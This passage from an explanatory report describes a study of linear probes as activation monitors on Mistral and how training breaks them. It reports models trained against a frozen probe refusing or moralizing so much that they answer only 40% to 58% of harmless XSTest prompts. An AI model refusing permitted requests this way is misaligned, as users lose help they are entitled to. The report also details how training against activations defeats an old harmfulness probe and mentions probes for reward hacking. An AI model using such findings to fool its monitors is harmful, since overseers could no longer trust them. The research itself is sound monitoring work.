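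This experiment also confirms that the angle is a poor guide to whether a probe still works. With the frozen copy, Mistral's harmfulness direction turned by about 50 degrees, and the old probe still had an AUROC of 0.84. When training acted on the activations, the direction turned only slightly more, by up to 62 degrees, but after 400 updates the old probe's AUROC was 0.30, meaning it usually ranked harmful answers below harmless ones. New linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87.

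In longer runs with the frozen copy, the old probe stayed accurate, but this did not guarantee useful behavior. The models began to answer harmful requests with long moralizing passages or repeated refusals, and they answered only 40% to 58% of harmless XSTest prompts.

Developers can often refit a probe by running the same labeled texts through the new model. Fel and colleagues did this for reward hacking and harmfulness, using attempts by the original model and answers from an existing dataset. Their results show that the trained models still represent these concepts in those texts. A deployed monitor has to detect the concepts in what the new model writes, which may look different, so developers also need labeled examples from the new model. Fel and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for the largest models and training runs.
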